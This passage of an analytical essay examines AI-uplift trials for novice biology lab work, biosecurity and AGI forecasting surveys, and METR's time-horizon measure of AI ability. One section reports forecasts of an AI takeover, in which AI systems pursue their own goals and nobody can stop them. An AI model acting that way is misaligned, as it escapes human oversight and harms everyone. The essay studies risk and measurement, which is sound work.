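The argument about the trial is part of a longer dispute over tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly under supervision. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that written protocols need adapting because water, equipment, reagents and expertise vary from place to place. On this view, anyone who expects step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting tips to remove the barrier defines tacit knowledge too narrowly. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* similarly stresses that developing a weapon requires repeated physical testing,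 however good the design.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They mainly argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only foundational laboratory skills, so it is little reassurance that advanced techniques take years to master.

The 2025 trial partly supports both sides. Cell culture involves keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the control group managed it within eight weeks without a teacher or a chatbot. Videos may be part of the reason, since they show movements that are hard to put into words. The 55% result supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But 17 people had a workable cloning plan and still failed, which is evidence that good instructions are often not enough, at least within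 the time they had.

The trial barely tested the point about local conditions. Participants used one well-equipped laboratory where staff had already tried out the tasks, so the staff had probably fixed any local problems that would have made every participant fail. Someone setting up a laboratory in a garage would have to find and solve such problems alone. Whether a model could help with that is a separate question from whether it can explain how to grow cells, and arguably a more important one.

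It would therefore be better to ask which steps require practice than whether tacit skill as a whole is a barrier. Even the steps that require practice stop most beginners, not all. If one novice in 15 can complete a task, as in the control group, the protection depends heavily on how many people try.

### Repeating the trial

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining the study. Righetti's account of running the trial, published by METR, helps explain the delay. Preparing and running it took four people more than a year, while AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. For most of the trial, the newest Claude model available to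 participants was Opus 4. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, three versions later.

Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months that covers several models at once, rather than one for every model. The results would be used to check whether cheaper benchmarks still predict anything about laboratory work, and companies would keep using the benchmarks for each release. This depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial gives a bad result. It would not work for an open-weight model, since its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

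Money is a smaller obstacle to such trials than the shortage of people who can organise them well. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat for each new model, but that advantage shrinks if models outscore experts within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use costs little.

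A repeat would also need enough participants to detect the effect it is looking for. If the control group again succeeds 6.6% of the time, a trial needs about 90 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, which Righetti uses as an example of a larger effect. Detecting a doubling, to 13.2%, would take about 350 per group. Giving participants more time might be cheaper than recruiting hundreds more, because a higher success rate in both groups would make the same relative effect easier to detect.

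It isn't clear whether such trials underestimate or overestimate how much AI would help a real attacker. Righetti takes underestimation seriously because a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and other companies may later build tools that make the same model more useful. A motivated attacker would also have longer to practise. Other features of the trial could have led to an overestimate. The models had no safety classifiers, so participants did not face the refusals that an ordinary user might. The control group could not ask anyone for advice, which probably made AI look more useful, since a real novice without AI could post a question on a forum.

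Trials with experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success would be harder to define. The 2025 trial could set its success criteria in advance because its tasks followed established methods. If a team were trying to design something new, researchers would have to decide what counts as success without knowing what a working result looks like. Righetti suggests starting pilot studies now for that reason.

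Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would require them. The classifiers that screen for questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a clear laboratory result before starting would have to delay its next model or release it without adequate protection.

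## Forecasts tied to human performance

Until someone repeats the laboratory trial, estimates of how much the next models will help novices have to rely partly on forecasts. Some forecasts concern parity, such as the year when AI will match a group of experts, and others concern outcomes, such as the chance of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, has run two surveys on AI and biology that included both kinds. Participants in the first underestimated how quickly models would improve, and those in the second overestimated how much models would help novices.

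### Too slow on a test

In the first survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The participants then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios, in each of which AI had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026. The experts' median rose to 1.5% for the scenario in which AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

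Most participants thought AI would not match that team until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so in April 2025, within months of the survey. They think models had probably also met a second condition, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

The experts' estimate of the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, though it would be if they were perfectly consistent forecasters. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance that AI matches the team by early 2026, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it does and 0.24% if it doesn't. The overall estimate is 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%, and the expert should raise it to 1.5% on learning that AI has matched the team. But a real expert might instead decide that the test was less important than it had seemed, because the 1.5% may have rested on an assumption that any AI able to beat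 virologists on the test could also do a great deal else.

The second survey offers some evidence that people did reason this way. It took place after o3's release, with a different panel and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and its median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%.

Another of the thirteen scenarios set a task standard instead of a human comparison. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The experts therefore considered a high score on a written test about as dangerous as widespread success at making a virus. The laboratory trial suggests that these are very different levels of ability. Only about 5% of participants in its AI group completed the three core tasks, even though they could use o3, the model that had matched the virologists. The answers are still defensible if the experts were thinking of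 trained people, since a model with a virologist's knowledge might help such people more than it helps novices.

The survey cannot show whether any of the risk estimates is right, and waiting will not help much. The chance of 20 years without such an epidemic is about 94% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and about 74% if it is 1.5%, so 20 years without one would only slightly favor the lower figure. The estimates are more useful for comparing policies. In the influenza scenario, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

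### Too hopeful about the laboratory

In the second survey, 77 people predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

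| Group | Respondents | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The prediction of 12% for novices without AI was not clearly wrong. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of the 76 people in the control group would succeed about 9% of the time. The predictions for novices with AI were too high for luck to explain. If the true rate were 27%, four or fewer of the 77 people in that group would succeed about one time in a million. If it were 16%, as superforecasters predicted, that would happen about 0.4% of the time.

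The virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the most about the work. Most of their error came from overestimating beginners in general, since their figure for novices without AI was already more than four times too high. People who have done cell culture for years may have forgotten how long it took them to learn. The trial's designers were also too optimistic. However, with only 17 virologists, none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples, so the order is likely but not certain.

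The virologists' two medians imply the smallest relative uplift, with AI multiplying the success rate by 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole panel. All three figures lie within the trial's wide 95% interval for the risk ratio, so the trial did not refute the predicted relative uplift, although it did refute the panel's prediction of how many novices with AI would succeed.

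### What the result did to estimates of risk

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents took the survey again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small compared with the original spread of estimates, the middle half of which ranged from 0.005% to 1%. That range narrowed considerably in the second round, but the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial's results may not explain all of the narrowing.

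A small change in the outbreak forecasts was reasonable because the definition of an outbreak included accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. Respondents lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to produce a virus from start to finish by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, against 5% of the control group, it was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would slightly more than double the estimated risk. At 50% success, the estimate was 1.3%. The estimates rise roughly linearly, by about 0.02 percentage points for each additional percentage point of novice success. Extending this line to zero success gives a risk of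 about 0.2%, which would be the part respondents attribute to accidents, states and trained people. This is a rough reading of three medians, but it explains why the risk rises proportionally less than the uplift.

After learning the results, the respondents predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030, so they did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. These forecasts could easily be too low, because 2026 models already avoid some of the bad advice that misled participants in the trial, and people who have just learned that they expected too much may well overcorrect.

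### How forecasters can make both mistakes

A new model's test score depends only on the model and how testers question it, so an improvement in the model shows up at once. In a laboratory, the result also depends on the novice. Suppose a task has three steps and a novice completes each one half the time, for an overall success rate of 12.5%. If AI guarantees success at one step, the rate rises to 25%. A forecaster who overlooks one of the other steps will predict 25% without AI and 50% with it, which gets the relative uplift right but doubles both success rates.

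The same forecaster may also underestimate how fast models learn to answer virology questions while overestimating how much those answers help a beginner. The two errors partly cancel in a forecast of epidemic risk, so a reasonable estimate does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial, perhaps because they tend to expect less change than others do. That tendency helps them predict what novices will achieve in eight weeks but makes them worse at predicting next year's test scores.

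The two biology surveys are weak evidence for a general rule because they had different participants and each tested only a few predictions against results. They do suggest asking three questions separately: when a model will reach a given score, how many novices would succeed with such a model, and how much their success would increase the danger. An error in the first answer would then not necessarily affect the others.

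### Every task and every occupation

Forecasts of parity also depend heavily on how the question describes parity. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions covered what would be feasible, not what society would adopt, and excluded cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

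The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The 2023 survey seems to be the latest with published results. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, but they do not appear to have come out as of early December 2026.

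The gap is odd because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ.

The gap between the task and occupation forecasts could be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is put. Adamczewski (2024) treats it this way in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The answers were certainly sensitive to presentation. Respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence answered about 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied about 34. Changing "task" to "occupation" nearly quadrupled the forecast, from 24 years to 93, so if framing is the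 whole explanation, its effect here is unusually strong.

Part of the gap may come from what respondents were asked first. Before estimating the date for all occupations, they estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This draws attention to the hardest cases, which determine the date for all occupations. Someone asked only about "every task" may think just of typical tasks. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. That could make its date earlier, but it would explain a gap of seven decades only if respondents expected a great deal of disruption.

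Respondents may also have considered laws and customs. The blogger thezvi suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that they might expect people to bar AI from at least one job. Anyone who answered on that basis misread the instruction to consider only feasibility, but the mistake is easy to make because a phrase like "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy with no workers left.

These explanations are compatible, and the published results don't separate them. Researchers could do so in a future survey by giving both groups the same lead-up questions, or by asking the same people for both dates and letting them explain any contradiction.

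Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. With some other changes to the method, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One reason for pooling is that people otherwise choose the date they like. Of seven papers that cited at least one of the two results, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. The objection is that the pooled date of 2073 matches neither group's answer, and if the questions measure different beliefs, averaging hides the difference. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis already pools the two answer formats, which also produce different results. Adamczewski claims only moderate confidence in the proposal.

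No single date describes these opinions well. The occupation forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so a median that falls between them represents few of the forecasters.

Under both definitions, the date also depends entirely on the last item machines become able to do. If machines could do 990 of 1,000 tasks by 2040 but not the last one until 2110, the date for every task would be 2110, even though most of the effect on wages, science and security would come long before. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the survey applied this objection to catastrophe, arguing that AI could kill everyone before it reached either milestone.

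### Defining AI by what it brings about

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, avoided the problem in 2016 by defining "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky noted that a system could meet this definition while lacking many human abilities. For instance, it could do so by automating research and still be unable to wire a house.

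The same people can forecast different dates for impact and parity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about both in April and May 2026. For parity, the institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

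The panel rated AI's impact on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would be at level 10, or 35% together. Their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25). Comparing averages with medians is rough, but it suggests that many experts think AI could rival agriculture in importance before it meets the definition of AGI.

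In the second half of 2026, several prominent people forecast much earlier dates. On November 25, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses the term for an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expected human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

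These forecasts differ from the panel's 2050 partly because the definitions differ. Matching a typical person is much easier than matching a professional at the 90th percentile in every desk job, and neither statement includes a limit on cost. But Legg and Hassabis probably also expect faster progress than the panel did. Accurate short-term predictions would not show who is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later.

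A parity forecast can be more useful if it specifies a decision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and use only AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They think it will likely come in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The definition compares AI with people on the work as a whole, so a system with odd weaknesses could still meet it if its strengths made up for them.

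Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, forecasts an outcome instead. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and nobody could stop them, not even a US president. This requires only that AI can win a conflict with the people who try to stop it, not that it is better than people at everything. A system with large gaps in its abilities might win, especially if nobody has found the gaps.

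Reports of the lectures and a podcast that followed give three probabilities, which are easy to confuse:

- about 10% for a takeover in the next year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*;
- close to 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026);
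- one in three that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows development, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

The third forecast is about whether an AI will be able to overthrow the government, and the other two are about whether a takeover will happen. The forecasts also rest on different assumptions, since the three-year figure applies only if companies fail to act. If the assumptions were the same, the first and third forecasts would imply that an AI able to overthrow the government within the year had about a 30% chance of doing so in that time. The first and second would imply that the yearly risk rises from 10% to about 25% in the second and third years. The three-year figure is partly a warning, and a company that heeded it would make a takeover less likely. If no takeover happens by the end of 2029, the forecast may have been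 too pessimistic, the precautions may have worked, or the world may have been lucky.

Forecasts of outcomes answer a more important question than forecasts of test scores, but they are harder to learn from. A takeover forecast offers almost no feedback before the event, and historians might need years to agree that an industrial revolution had begun. Forecasts of test scores can prove wrong within months, as in the first biology survey, so forecasters can correct them. A compromise is to forecast intermediate outcomes, such as the share of novices who will produce a set quantity of harmless virus within eight weeks. The novices' success would be much closer to the feared event than a test score is, and a trial could check the forecast before any catastrophe.

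## Human working time as a measure of AI ability

Many forecasters of AI progress rely on a chart from METR that expresses each model's ability in human working time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. People who repost the chart often imply that models will soon replace much of the world's office staff.

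A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, so it succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The figure doesn't show how long the model can work alone. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

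### Tasks, people and times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 were software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. For example, converting data from one format to another took people 56 minutes. The remaining seven were machine learning research problems, each rated at a fixed eight hours. A program scores the result of every task.

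METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the longer tasks in the same computing environment as the models. It recorded their screens and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks. People made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. METR uses the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better than the ordinary average. Ordinary averages would give task lengths about 25% longer.

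Failed attempts do not count towards a task's length. This excludes nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks, since only 286 of 558 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks and move to ones where they expected to earn more.

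Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish a task in an hour and two others give up after four hours, METR would call it a one-hour task, although a typical professional might need much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people they had hired. It was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a longer horizon in the same study, at 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, which is plausible. Still, a model with an eight-hour horizon is better at eight-hour tasks than the hired professionals were, since fewer than half of their attempts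 at tasks that long succeeded.

### From success rates to a horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. The research problems have continuous scores, so METR used a human-referenced pass mark, the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

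Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of *h* and *b* are those that best match the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and faces a task that takes people 240 minutes. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is −2. With an illustrative *b* of 0.6, the model's probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. For a 15-minute task, two doublings shorter than the horizon, it is about 77%.

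Educational testers use similar curves, but they usually estimate how hard a question is from the answers of the people taking the test. METR measures difficulty by human working time instead. This gives the result a unit anyone can understand, but it also makes every model's score depend on the people METR timed.

By this method, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. From then until early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

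### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues tested how much the choice of people matters, using real jobs from one of METR's software projects. They compared the project's maintainers, who knew the code, with contractors who had never seen it. The table lists the four jobs both groups attempted.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | Acceptable as it was |
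| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | About 5.5 | Needed changes first |
| Half of a job that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 14 | Acceptable as it was |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | Acceptable, with small flaws |

The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Adding the comments was the easiest job for maintainers, but three models from 2024 failed at it in about 30 attempts. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

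Four jobs from one project are a small sample, and the gap is probably narrower on METR's test tasks, which require little background knowledge. METR acknowledges on the web page where it publishes its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the human times are probably too long for experts who know a project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelance contractor.

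If the right comparison is with people five times as fast as METR's contractors, all the human times fall to a fifth, and so do the horizons. A ten-hour horizon becomes a two-hour one. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, models would reach any given horizon about 16 months later than the contractors' times suggest. With the 18-fold difference from the last row of the table, the delay would be about 29 months.

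The best group of people to time depends on the decision being made. A company that wants to know whether a model could do its own engineers' work should use the maintainers' times. Contractors are a better comparison for someone breaking into a computer network, because neither has worked with the system before. Romero and colleagues say METR's scale makes comparisons between people and models more meaningful, but that its human sample is very specific and biased.

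### Whether human time measures difficulty for a model

A common objection is that the time a person needs for a task may be a poor indicator of how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some simple spatial reasoning problems are hard for models, while other tasks would take people an extremely long time but AI very little.

METR replies that human time predicts success well on average. Across the original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Human time is a much weaker predictor for any single task. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

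In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human times for those tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

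One possible cause is the time people spend reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. In METR's recordings, this took between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on tasks of five to 15 minutes, so a ten-minute task may contain little more real work than a four-minute one.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units. Nobody knows, for example, whether an increase in the horizon from two hours to four is as large an improvement as one from 20 to 40. If Lewis is right, exponential growth in the horizon is growth in hours of human work, and ability itself might be growing faster or slower. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is evidence that the units do vary, at least at the short end. The objection matters less to someone who wants to know which jobs a model can do, because hours describe the job directly.

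Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A horizon therefore means little unless the field is specified, and METR's figures apply mainly to software.

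### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, automatic scoring and no colleagues to consult, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

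Among tasks of the same length, each additional point of messiness lowered models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that trend continued, their success rate would be at least 47 percentage points lower on a research paper than on an average task of equal length. This extrapolation is uncertain because the suite contained no tasks that messy.

METR's main defense is that models were improving at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite. This supports using the trend, but even the messier half was clean compared with the work in an ordinary job.

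The gap may also persist. Kwa notes that AI companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance on real work. METR later found that models' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

In November 2026 METR published results on tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The design task is close to a task-referenced test, because a design passes if METR could use it, regardless of how long a person would need to produce one. A time horizon in hours would not have revealed this weakness,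 because it is calculated from tasks with answers that a program can check.

### Success half the time

A model that succeeds half the time is unsuitable for work where mistakes are serious or hard to detect. Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that a model's 50% horizon does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to it. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

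The formula shows how much the time horizon depends on the chosen success rate. The table uses the same invented model, with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a *b* of 0.6.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 12 hours 40 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | About 12 minutes |
| 99% | About 18 seconds |

The first and last rows should not be taken literally. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the middle and both ends separately. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

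For dangerous tasks, the appropriate success rate may be higher or lower than 50%, depending on whether the attacker can try again. An attacker who can retry may need a success rate of only 10%, and at that rate the hypothetical model's time horizon is more than 12 times as long as its 50% horizon.

Repeated attempts help less, however, than they would if each had an independent chance of success. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even with ten attempts it would complete at most about two-thirds of them. Knowing which tasks a model never completes would be more useful for judging danger than a more precise 50% horizon.

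### When models outrun the timed tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons. The table gives some of the new estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
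| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of a later version of GPT-4 by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

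The intervals are widest for the newest models because measuring a horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. By February, METR (2026) was calling the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". David Rein of METR wrote in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no later models to the original chart.

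METR had also timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. Timing people on much longer tasks would be very expensive. Having four people each spend a working month of 167 hours on the same task would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of the time people spent on the whole original suite. Some of them would probably fail, and their times would not count.

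Estimates of how long people need for a task are a risky substitute for measured times. Kwa and colleagues timed METR's contractors on four tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, that annotators had estimated would each take under 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Part of the difference arose because the annotators had imagined an engineer who already knew the code. On two tasks estimated at one to four hours, the contractors took two to three hours, within the estimate.

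*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from models' results, using a difficulty scale calibrated on tasks that people have done. This would be far cheaper than hiring people for every new benchmark. But it assumes that tasks that are hard for models also take people a long time, which is the point in dispute. The method would overestimate the human time for a task that is quick for people but hard for models.

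METR's own solution, in November 2026, was to add tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks that test judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Progress has clearly been fast, but the "week" seems to depend largely on estimates of how long people would take, so it is a weaker human comparison than the one-hour horizons of early 2025.

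### What METR thinks the trend can support

METR is more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts but the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

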